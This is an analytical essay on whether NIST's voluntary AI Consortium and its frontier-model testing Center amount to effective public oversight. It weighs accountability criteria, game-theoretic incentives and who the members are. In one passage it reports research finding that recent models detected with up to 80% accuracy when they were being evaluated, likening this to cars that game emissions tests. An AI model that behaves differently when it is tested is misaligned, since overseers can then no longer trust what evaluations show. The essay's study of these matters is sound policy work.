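# Government convening of AI companies through standards bodies: does it yield effective safety oversight?

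## The consortium, the testing center and the terms used

The NIST AI Consortium is a group of more than 280 companies, universities, civil society organizations and public agencies that work with the US government on ways to measure and test artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the consortium. NIST also has a testing unit, the Center, which examines individual companies' most capable AI models, called frontier models, under separate agreements with those companies. Developers take part in both voluntarily. Supporters regard this arrangement as a form of public oversight, while critics reply that voluntary collaboration does not bind the companies that most need watching.

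### NIST and its task

Congress founded NIST in 1901 to look after the country's measurements. Its atomic clocks keep official US time, and according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), it is widely credited with setting American encryption, cellular and internet standards. NIST is not a regulator and does not license AI products, order recalls or fine developers. In *Working Together to Get Technologies to Market*, NIST describes its mission as promoting US innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. Helping industry is therefore part of NIST's job, which matters when considering it as a check on industry.

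The choice of a standards agency makes more sense given the technical work the Biden administration wanted done in 2023. On October 30 of that year, President Biden issued an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. An executive order can direct federal agencies to use their existing powers, but it cannot give them new authority over private companies. Three days after the order, NIST (2023) described its technical tasks in a call for collaborators. It was to write guidance on generative AI to accompany the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that it had released that January. It was also to write guidance on telling human-made content from AI-made content, start work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, and create environments for testing them.

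These tasks addressed a gap in measurement. In the Consortium's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST wrote that putting its framework to use would require specific improvements in the ability to evaluate AI systems. A government that wants safe models must be able to check whether a given model is safe, and few agreed methods for doing so existed. NIST was well suited to this problem because it had spent a century developing measurement methods with industry. It could also start at once because the notice relied on existing statutes, including one that lets federal laboratories do joint research with outsiders.

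### The Consortium

NIST published the founding notice on November 2, 2023, and invited organizations to apply. It wanted the Consortium to provide a "convening space" where members could share information, support joint research projects, and evaluate "test systems and prototypes" to improve future measurement. The last purpose means trying out measuring tools, not testing products. NIST now has members state, whenever they describe the Consortium in public, that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

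The application window was originally due to close on December 2, 2023, but it stayed open until mid-January, and by then NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest. The Consortium had just over 200 members when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced its creation on February 8, 2024. NIST's founding list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Bank of America, the Cleveland Clinic, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the New York Public Library. By May 2026, according to NIST, the Consortium had brought together more than 280 organizations.

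Members generally join by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a US government guide to types of contract, defines a CRADA as an agreement between a federal laboratory and one or more non-federal parties to carry out specified research or development. The laboratory can contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but it cannot pay its partners. Under the general terms in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a partner may cover some or all of the cost of NIST's own work. The agency may also keep a partner's proprietary information from disclosure for up to five years. These terms suit joint research, but signing a CRADA does not in itself mean accepting conditions on which AI systems a company may build or sell.

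The Consortium's version does restrict members in one way, by limiting what they may say. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organizations can join, each must name every person who takes part, and the amended CRADA limits public statements about the Consortium to a single approved paragraph. Members may repost news about the Consortium only if it comes from NIST, and they are to send NIST drafts of outside articles, such as op-eds, for clearance. These rules are probably meant to stop companies from advertising a government endorsement they do not have. But they apply equally to privacy groups and software vendors, and they leave a member who thinks the work is going badly little room to say so.

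That matters more because little else is public. NIST promised in 2023 that the work would be "open and transparent". But FedScoop reported in 2026, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, that the agency had not shared records of the Consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear what the group was doing. NIST's application page now offers members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

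The consortium took its current name on May 29, 2026, and was previously called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, or AISIC. President Trump had already repealed the Biden order that led to its creation, and his administration gave it a new purpose in the 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST announced that the consortium would focus on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology, and that six task groups would do the work.

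The expertise NIST has requested from applicants shows the change better than the new name does. In its 2023 notice, NIST sought expertise in AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), among other fields. None of those five appears in the list on the application page, updated in October 2026. NIST has added security vulnerabilities and kept governance, testing and evaluation, explainability and economic analysis. The shift away from safety is real but partial, and NIST is also restarting a task group on chemical and biological security from the Consortium's earlier period.

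The legal form did not change. Existing members sign an amendment to their CRADA, and new ones can apply at any time. In late July 2026 NIST told members it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests little had been happening before then.

### The Center

The Center has had three names. The Biden administration announced it on November 1, 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 24, 2026, the date of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

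The latest name follows an order that Trump signed in late September 2026, telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their writing. As TechRadar explained in *'Yes, we will make that change'*, the order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already defines as AI. In a NIST document from late 2026, "SI" therefore means AI in general, not the hypothetical system far beyond human ability that researchers call superintelligence.

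The Center's duties have changed less than its name. In 2025, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its primary role appeared "more or less the same" as before. The duties that NIST lists under the third name match almost word for word those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their systems for risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Its duty to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology is an odd one for a watchdog.

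People often confuse the Center with the Consortium, partly because of NIST's own announcements. The 2023 call for members described the Consortium as a "core element" of the new Institute, and the launch announcement placed it "under" the Institute. The type of contract does not distinguish them either, since the Center has its own CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit, according to NIST. NIST's FAQs include a question about how the Consortium relates to the agency's other AI research, but the answer repeats the Consortium's mission and does not mention the Center.

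The Consortium is a large membership body that develops shared methods, while the Center is a government team that applies methods to particular models, one developer at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic were founding members of the Consortium and also signed the Center's first testing agreements, which MeriTalk reported were a step toward giving the government access to their latest models. Other organizations have only one of these ties to NIST. The New York Public Library belongs to the Consortium but has no frontier model to test. Elon Musk's company xAI is not on the list of founding members, but *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes new testing agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

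Confusing the Consortium with the Center leads to bad arguments on both sides. If the Center finds a flaw in an unreleased model, that isn't evidence that the Consortium works, and the Center's tests could be strong even if the Consortium discloses nothing about its meetings. The Consortium's membership of 280 also doesn't show how many models the government has examined.

### Standards, and what convening is not

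A standard is a documented specification or method that a group has agreed on, such as the dimensions of a screw thread or the steps of a laboratory test. In AI, a standard might set out how to test a model for a dangerous ability, or what a developer should record about its training data. Much of a standard's value comes from the agreement, because if two laboratories test a model in the same way, an outsider can compare their results.

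Such a standard is voluntary when nobody has a legal duty to follow it. It can gain force later if a legislature writes it into law, a customer writes it into a contract, or a court uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. NIST does not need to issue AI standards by itself, and its plan for the Consortium relies on other organizations. Members will help write what NIST calls "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST will then submit to the private-sector process for making standards.

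"Standards" can also loosely mean limits. When Lutnick announced the Center's second name, he complained of censorship and regulation and said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The same Commerce statement assigns the Center to help industry develop voluntary standards, which limit only those who choose to adopt them.

Convening means bringing companies and others together to share information and agree on methods, without any power to compel them. It is one of several ways a government can deal with an industry, and the differences are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose a government worries that an AI model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Researchers call the extra help a person gets from a model "uplift".

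NIST is convening when it gathers developers, biologists and independent testers to compare how they measure uplift and agree on a common method. The government provides a meeting place, staff and some direction, but it cannot force a developer to attend, disclose its own test results, or use the method afterwards.

Consultation gives outsiders a smaller role. An agency writes a text, asks them for their views, and decides what to do with those views. NIST did this in November 2026, when it published draft guidance on measuring uplift and invited public comments until February 22, 2027. People can comment without a CRADA, but they do not take part in the drafting.

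In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines a model, or the company's records and procedures, and reports whether they meet a standard. The Center's evaluations are closer to audits than anything the Consortium does, although the Center works by agreement with the company. Auditors need to know beforehand what counts as a pass, and convening is one way to decide that.

Under a license requirement for frontier models, a company could not release a model until an authority gave permission, and the authority could refuse because of a high uplift score. Regulation is a broader term for legally binding rules with penalties for breaking them. A regulator may use licenses or compulsory audits, or it may set a rule and punish violations afterward. NIST has no power to license or regulate AI developers, and neither the Consortium nor the Center gives it any.

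These instruments can build on one another. Auditors could adopt a test that Consortium members develop together, and a statute could later require it. The test could also go unused. The outcome depends on people outside the Consortium as well as on the quality of the test.

The National's headline about the renaming called the Consortium an "AI oversight body". The dispute is over whether that description is right, and so whether a standards agency that convenes AI companies, and tests their models only with their agreement, gives the public effective oversight of what those companies do.

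## What oversight requires, and the argument that convening supplies it

Oversight means an independent party's ability to see what a developer does, judge it against a standard, and cause a change when the developer falls short. Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help a novice make a weapon. Someone outside the company must be able to examine the model (sight), know how much help is too much (a standard), reach a conclusion the company can't dictate (independent judgment), and make the company fix the model or hold it back (consequence).

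This definition is close to one that political scientists use for accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars consider reporting and debate enough, without consequences. Bovens included consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, distinguishes answering to someone from volunteering information.

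He also distinguished accountability from two things that people often mistake for it. Transparency alone isn't enough, because a company can publish a great deal without putting it before anyone whose job is to scrutinize it. Nor are consultation and participation, since people who help write a policy contribute beforehand, while accountability concerns what the actor has already done. On this view, the Consortium's meeting of 280 organizations to draft test methods is not accountability.

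Bovens allowed that the obligation to explain oneself can be informal or even self-imposed, and he gave voluntary audits as an example. So AI developers who signed up freely can still be accountable, if they answer to somebody after signing up.

Bovens was writing about public officials in Europe, and AI poses a further difficulty because much of the worry concerns unreleased models. Writers on AI have still arrived at similar lists. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names three building blocks for governing frontier models: standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to ensure compliance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, calls for sufficient access, evaluators' independence, and accountability for responding to what they find.

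### Hard cases

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, meets the whole definition. Its staff crash-test cars with dummies, analyze and publish the results, and set national standards, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Carmakers must follow those standards. The article contrasted this with AI, where President Trump asked leading companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

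The comparison is fair as far as legal powers go, but an AI tester with all of NHTSA's powers would still have a harder job. NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer, whereas nobody can buy an unreleased model. A crash also produces a physical reading. A test of an AI model can show that the model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes in comparing AI evaluation with nuclear inspection. The paper also cites research in which recent models detected with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a similar problem in car testing, where some carmakers' vehicles recognized an emissions test and adjusted their performance to pass it.

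A consortium that issues a documentation template is much further from the definition. In December 2024, consortium members presented findings on a voluntary template that organizations could use to share data on how they manage the risks of generative AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. The template supplies part of a standard because it sets out what a careful developer should write down. But nobody can examine a developer until it fills in the form and hands it over, and nobody is assigned to read the answers and object to them. So the template is not oversight, though it could become part of it if a state required developers to file the form with an agency that could penalize false answers. This is plausible because many recent bills on independent AI testing rely on existing guidance, their drafters having found no settled standards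 to cite, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) noted in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

A government test is harder to classify as oversight when only the developer learns the result. By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* listed "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of its agreements with developers. The Center has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing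 framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Secrecy alone doesn't disqualify a test as oversight. Bovens's forum can be a single official, and there are good reasons not to publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. In a confidential test, the government can examine the model and presumably applies some standard to it. The weakness is in the consequences. Fixing a flaw makes the model safer, but the developer decides whether to fix it, and if it ignores the finding, no legislator, customer or journalist will know. Unless officials have some other way to press the company, the arrangement is closer to unpaid advice than to oversight. The public also has no way to check the government's own testers.

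By Bovens's reasoning, an evaluator who can publish but not block a release still provides oversight if they decide what to publish and someone with power is paying attention. He pointed out that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually can't enforce them. Parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens also counted bad publicity as a consequence in its own right.

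Rost applied Bovens's conditions to several bodies and rated each on a four-point scale. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes evaluation reports but cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or stop its deployment. Rost rated it "adequate" on accountability and "failing" on the ability to correct. The US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall medical devices that use AI, got "strong" on both. The voluntary commitments of AI companies got "failing" on accountability. These are one analyst's judgments, and Rost asks others to repeat them, but the British institute's split rating suggests that publishing evaluations can provide adequate accountability without giving the evaluator the ability to correct problems.

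Many evaluators don't control publication. Kalkar and colleagues wrote that developers largely decide what outside evaluators assess, who conducts the tests, who pays and what the public can read. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish is in much the same position as a government tester whose findings stay private.

### The case for convening

Supporters of convening think the US government couldn't set up an NHTSA for AI, or would do it badly, and officials of both parties have used this argument. Before the Consortium existed, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a summit in Britain, "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," as quoted in Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* (2023). Her successor, Howard Lutnick, described the Center as a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's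 *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

Part of the argument is that companies have expertise the government lacks. Clark and Hadfield, who both had ties to OpenAI when they wrote, observed that much of the knowledge about AI's dangers is in company laboratories, and that the people who write regulations mostly trained in the humanities and social sciences. They also noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. The Center gets $10 million a year. A consortium gives the government access to experts it can't afford to hire. When this one began, NIST called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet established.

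Testing a model properly also takes data, logs and access that only its developer can give. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a regulator without this information may be too strict or too lenient. Cooperation can give testers extensive access. NIST reported that developers frequently give the Center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the underlying system can do. A company that expected the process to end in a fine might hand over only what the law required.

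The argument for convening also rests on speed. A legislature can take years to pass a rule about a technology that changes in months, and a badly written rule can increase risk. "To keep pace with AI, we have to move fast," said Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of the Consortium. He wanted government, companies and universities "rowing in the same direction". Members of a working group can revise a test method as soon as they find it no longer works, without waiting for a vote in Congress.

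Finally, rivals need somewhere to meet. If they agree in private to hold back a product, they can look like a cartel, and each may suspect the others of writing a standard to suit themselves. A public agency with no product to sell is a more acceptable host. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, argued in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing* (2024) that the agency's openness increases "buy-in", which leads people to adopt its guidance widely. Industry groups liked the approach. Lekas, of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, praised the Institute as a way to keep the country ahead in AI while reflecting the interests of industry, civil society and the public sector.

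Companies may also have their own reasons to take part. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, a speech to an international network of government testing institutes, Raimondo argued that "safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption", and that this work would help avoid overly burdensome regulation. If she is right, developers want much of what the government wants, and officials mainly have to help them organize it. The supporters' strongest argument is that convening gets the government most of what a regulator would need, sooner and from the people who have it. This argument doesn't treat convening as a substitute for law.

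Critics can accept nearly all these facts and draw the opposite conclusion. Clark and Hadfield's list of the ordinary routes to regulatory capture, the bending of public decisions toward industry's interests, includes regulators' dependence on information from industry and the professional networks the two share. A government that convenes companies because it lacks expertise will struggle to notice when those companies are steering it. Clark and Hadfield also thought that private standard-setting serves the public only indirectly, through companies' concern for their reputations. The value of convening therefore depends largely on whether it builds the government's own ability to test and judge AI systems or replaces it.

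### Five conditions

For convening to amount to effective oversight, five things have to be true together.

1. The affected parties are represented. NHTSA has a statute behind it and can write a rule without every group in the room. The Consortium has no such mandate, so its standards are the public's only if the public had a hand in them. The people who attend also decide which harms are worth measuring. Anderljung and colleagues wanted, at a minimum, AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives to take part in setting standards. This condition fails if affected groups are missing, or if they come to the meetings and no text ever changes because of them.

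2. The gathering yields usable standards. Without an agreed method, one expert's "safe" is another's "reckless" and a developer can choose between them. A standard is usable if two competent testers would get roughly the same result and both would know which results count as a failure. General advice to manage risk carefully doesn't meet that test. Nor does a good method that members finish only after the models it was meant for have gone out of use.

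3. Government gains access to what matters. Officials have to reach the systems and records in which a serious danger would show up, early enough to do something about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators get the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work. Kalkar and colleagues cited reports of developers limiting what evaluators could learn about a model and demanding results on very short timelines. If companies can choose which models the government sees, or turn down a request without anyone finding out, this condition doesn't hold.

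4. Developers comply. Most companies will run a test that costs nothing, so the telling cases are the expensive ones. Suppose a developer follows the agreed method for a minor release and drops it when a rival is about to launch something better. That would count heavily against the supporters, even if the developer had a perfect record up to then.

5. Someone acts when they do not. In the speech in which she said the Institute "is not a regulator", Raimondo also said that if officials can't certify a system as safe, "it shouldn't be released". The two statements are compatible only if somebody else can stop the release, whether that is another agency, a court, a large customer or the company's own board. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for mostly private auditors, on the ground that governments would struggle to keep up. It still wants public authorities to set the rules and enforce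 them as a backstop, because audits could otherwise turn into "compliance theater". One clear case in which officials knew of a serious failing, and the developer released the model unchanged at no cost to itself, would be strong evidence against this condition.

Independent judgment isn't listed separately because it is part of several of the conditions. Judgment is weak when developers mostly wrote the method used to judge them, or when they can end a tester's access at will. Testers also need some distance from politicians. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that Center officials now report informally to a White House office, and some critics worry that the Center could alter or tone down its findings in deference to the industry.

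Convening could still be useful if it failed one condition. A consortium that only produced good tests would still be valuable, and a confidential warning can lead a company to fix a dangerous model. The conditions apply to the stronger claim that convening gives the public oversight.

### When agreement is enough

Conditions 4 and 5 are closely linked, because the power to punish developers matters less if they would comply anyway. Askell and colleagues treated this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all behaved responsibly, but each thinks it would do better by behaving irresponsibly. Some collective action problems are much easier to solve than others.

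Two hypothetical firms, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a costly safety test. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for each firm, with A's payoff first. In this version, which game theorists call a Stag Hunt, both firms do best when both adopt the test.

| Illustration 1: Stag Hunt | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A skips | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

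A should do what it expects B to do, because adopting gives A 4 rather than 3 if B adopts, and skipping gives A 2 rather than 1 if B skips. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B adopting. Adopting is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and skipping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Adopting is better whenever *p* is above one half.

Convening is well suited to this problem. The firms can raise *p* by meeting, agreeing on a method and announcing that they will use it. Once both have adopted the test, neither gains by dropping it, so the agreement holds without any penalty.

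If the test costs more, or a firm gains more by being ahead of a rival that has slowed down to run it, the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Illustration 2: Prisoner's Dilemma | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A gains 1 by skipping the test, whether B adopts it (4 instead of 3) or skips it (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both skip and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by adopting it. Trust doesn't help, because A would do better by skipping the test even if it were certain that B would adopt it.

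With these payoffs, an expected penalty above 1 changes A's decision. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty must exceed 4. A firm's payoff from cheating successfully is also 4.

Convening and voluntary testing can both lower the required penalty. If a shared test method saves each adopter 0.5, a firm gains only 0.5 by skipping, and at a 25% chance of detection a penalty above 2 is enough. If access to models instead raises the chance of detection to 50%, the required penalty also falls from 4 to 2. With both changes, it falls to 1. But neither change creates a penalty. Without one, a firm that skips still comes out 0.5 ahead under the shared method, however good the detection is.

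The one exception is that if the shared method saved each adopter more than 1, adopting it would be profitable even without a penalty. That could happen where most of the expense lies in designing the test, because firms can split that work. It is less likely where the expense comes from delaying a launch or leaving out a profitable feature, because a better test method doesn't recover the lost time or sales.

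Askell and colleagues left open how serious the collective action problem among AI developers would be. They believed that many companies would prefer safer development if rivals did the same, and noted that being first to market isn't always an advantage, but they argued that close competition makes the problem worse. Which of the two games developers play probably depends on the measure. Sharing information about how attackers get around safeguards looks like a Stag Hunt, because companies give up little by doing it and everyone benefits. Postponing a flagship model while a rival prepares its own looks more like a Prisoner's Dilemma. If so, convening works best on the measures that companies find easiest to accept.

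### Reputation as a penalty

Supporters reasonably reply that a penalty doesn't have to be a fine. A company that skips a test it promised to run may lose customers or staff, and its rivals may stop cooperating with it. Developers also face the same choice with each new model, and Askell and colleagues thought that such repetition generally makes cooperation easier.

The Prisoner's Dilemma above shows how this could work. Suppose the two firms play it repeatedly, and both permanently stop testing once one discovers that the other has skipped it. A firm that skips gains 1 now, but after discovery it gets 1 in each round instead of 3. If discovery is certain, testing is the better choice for any firm that values the next round at more than one third of the present one. If the chance of discovery is 25%, that threshold rises to two thirds. So better access can support cooperation by making discovery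 more likely, even when no official has the power to punish.

But the punishment in this story is that both firms give up the test, and much of the harm falls on the public. Askell and colleagues also warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single game than a repeated one, since a firm that pulls far enough ahead has less reason to care what its rivals do next.

Customers could impose a simpler penalty by leaving, but only if they knew what had happened. Most can't judge the safety of a complex AI system, and many of the people it might harm aren't customers. When a government tester finds a problem and tells only the developer, customers don't find out. The reputation argument therefore depends on testers publishing what they find, and the Center's silence weakens it.

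Anderljung and colleagues thought that publicly naming companies could be an important deterrent "when combined with other regulatory tools". Experience in other industries may support this. Askell and colleagues suggested that self-regulation has a better record in the US nuclear industry than in the chemical industry partly because a government regulator backs it.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation "an important first step" and wanted governments to support it, because it builds the skills and organizations that a stricter system would later need. The group of 24 included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not every author endorsed every claim. European product-safety law, for example, has relied since the 1980s on technical standards to spell out what a legal phrase such as "sufficiently robust" means in practice. But the group judged that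 self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models. They suggested that governments might need to let a supervisory authority fine developers or keep them out of the market, or might require a license to deploy the riskiest systems.

They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, because they thought licensing might impose burdens out of proportion to the risks. They thought standards work should start early and enforcement should follow as the dangers grew. If that is right, the Consortium's value as oversight depends a good deal on whether anyone provides enforcement. Some enforcement is coming at state level. Kalkar and colleagues reported that an Illinois law enacted in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

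## Who takes part, and whether the public is represented

The first condition for effective oversight is that the people AI affects help write the standards and have some influence over the result. Participation is easier to check than influence, because NIST published the names of the Consortium's founding members.

In the count below, each distinct name on that list is one member, so two centers at the University of Oklahoma count as two and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that NIST listed twice, counts once. The row for companies includes banks, consultancies and law firms, and the row for other nonprofits includes hospitals, think tanks and professional societies.

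| Type of founding member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% |
| Trade and industry groups | 15 | 7% |
| Universities and their centers | 38 | 17% |
| Other nonprofits | 51 | 23% |
| Public bodies | 3 | 1% |
| Total | 224 | 100% |

Companies and industry groups make up 59% of the members. A few bodies could go in either of two rows. For example, the Partnership on AI has both companies and charities as members. Moving these bodies would change the 59% figure by only about two points.

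The 59% overstates the weight of the companies that most need oversight. By a rough count, only about 15 of the 117 companies were training large general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Cohere. The other hundred or so include Visa, Pfizer, the tractor maker Deere and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. The companies' interests also differ. A bank that buys AI software benefits when a demanding test exposes a bad product, but the seller doesn't. Consultancies such as Deloitte and KPMG can earn money from any standard that requires extensive assessment, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

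Civil society groups are harder to count. The 51 other nonprofits include the Cleveland Clinic, the RAND Corporation and technical groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behavior. Between 10 and 15 members, or about 5% to 7% of the total, mainly speak for workers, consumers or particular communities, or defend civil liberties. They include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance, UnidosUS and Queer in AI. The only labor body, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, had provisional membership. The public bodies were the federal agency that runs Medicare and the technology offices of California and Kansas.

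So affected groups were included at the start, although there were few of them. The membership list can't show how much each member does. One organization may send one person to one meeting a year while another sends ten people every week, and, as FedScoop reported, NIST has not shared records of the meetings.

### Getting in and setting the agenda

When NIST called for members in 2023, its director said the Consortium would bring government agencies and companies together with "impacted communities". The entry requirements, however, concern what an organization can supply rather than whom it represents. NIST expects members to bring technical expertise in listed fields, along with models, data or products, support for shared infrastructure, or workshop space. Each applicant writes a letter describing its intended role, expertise and the tools it would use. NIST screens the applicants and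 accepts those with complete letters, first come, first served.

That procedure is fair to applicants but does not balance the membership. If forty software vendors apply before one tenants' association does, NIST's stated rule gives the association no priority. A group of patients whose hospital uses a faulty diagnostic system would have to present its experience as technical expertise. One of those patients could not join alone, because only organizations can be members.

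The application page lists no membership fee, so the main burden is probably staff time, which small groups will find harder to spare. Members must name everyone who takes part, including people who help informally or for a short time, and a new team member can't start until NIST has returned a signed amendment. This paperwork is routine for a large company, but for a charity with one technology specialist it adds to the time already spent on meetings and reading. NIST can't use the CRADA to cover that specialist's salary.

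The government formally chooses the agenda. NIST selected the Consortium's focus areas according to "current domestic priorities", and it tells applicants that activities may change with the priorities of NIST and the US government. Members presumably influence the details once a group is running, but the six task groups of 2026 were already in NIST's plan before most of the new members could have joined. A topic can also stay on the agenda while its purpose changes. The group with "Bias Effects" in its name will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. That goal is reasonable, but a fair-housing group usually means something else by work on bias.

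### The Society and Technology group

The best public account of a civil society group trying to change the agenda comes from Serena Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, a research institute and founding member. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, described a NIST workshop in November 2023, held while the agency was still recruiting. NIST proposed several working groups, including one on Society and Technology. Oduro asked for all the groups, not just that one, to address civil society's concerns. She reasoned that discrimination can come up when someone is evaluating a model, attacking it to find weaknesses or studying fake images.

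According to Oduro, NIST never addressed the point, and the Society and Technology group became the Safety & Security group. She saw this as an early sign that AI safety work was competing with work on the harms AI already does to the public.

NIST's slides for the workshop, *A USAISI Workshop*, confirm part of her account. They list four proposed groups: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and Society and Technology. They also suggest that the fourth group's planned work never quite matched its name. NIST gave it two topics, standards and putting the agency's risk management framework into practice, and did not mention discrimination under any of the four groups.

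The rest depends on Oduro's word, since there are no public minutes showing who wanted the change or why. She didn't name a company that asked for it, and officials may have had a mundane reason, such as fitting the groups to the tasks in President Biden's executive order. Her account is decent evidence that a civil society request failed, but weak evidence that industry defeated it. It also shows that the narrowing began under Biden, when NIST was still advertising for experts in fairness and responsible AI.

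*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April 2025 that President Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. By October 2026, NIST had stopped asking for expertise in four fields from its 2023 call, which were safety, fairness, interaction between people and AI, and "socio-technical methodologies" (ways of studying a system together with the people and institutions around it). An expert in discrimination can still apply under governance or testing, but NIST no longer asks for that knowledge by name, so officials have one less reason to think of it when deciding what to work on.

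### What members may say

A civil society group has no frontier model to offer or withhold inside a consortium, so much of its influence comes from being able to tell the public when something is going wrong. NIST's 2026 rules on public statements therefore reduce such a group's influence more than a company's.

Members must have op-eds cleared and must keep to one approved paragraph when they make public statements about the Consortium. The paragraph describes a collaboration on measurement science to promote "innovative and secure" AI and disclaims any endorsement of products. NIST tells members that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" if they go beyond the text.

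NIST was much less strict when the Consortium began. It published members' own statements about joining, including one in which the software company Alteryx linked the Institute to its own commitment to responsible AI. Statements like that show why NIST might worry about implied endorsements. With so many members, it is also simpler to give everyone the same paragraph than to argue over each press release.

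Preventing false endorsements is a good reason to restrict what members say about their products, but little reason to restrict criticism. NIST could have banned claims of endorsement and required the disclaimer while leaving members free to say that a task group was ignoring them. Oduro's article recounted a dispute over the working groups and expressed doubt that the Consortium's future collaborations would succeed. If an employee of a member that had signed the 2026 amendment wrote the same article today, the rules would seem to require NIST to clear it first, so the agency would be reviewing a complaint about itself.

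The rules don't prove that NIST has blocked any criticism, and its staff may readily approve critical articles. Members may still withhold criticism if they don't know what "appropriate action" means. A watchdog group can avoid this problem by not joining, but then it can't see the full list of activities, which NIST gives only to members.

### How industry could steer the work

Regulatory capture can occur without bribery or bad intentions. NIST needs developers' models, data and engineers for this work, and a developer that dislikes where a task group is heading can contribute less. Officials who know this may avoid topics that developers would dislike without anyone asking them to. Companies can also afford to send staff to every meeting. Whoever brings the first draft has an advantage over those who comment on it, because the discussion starts from that draft's definitions.

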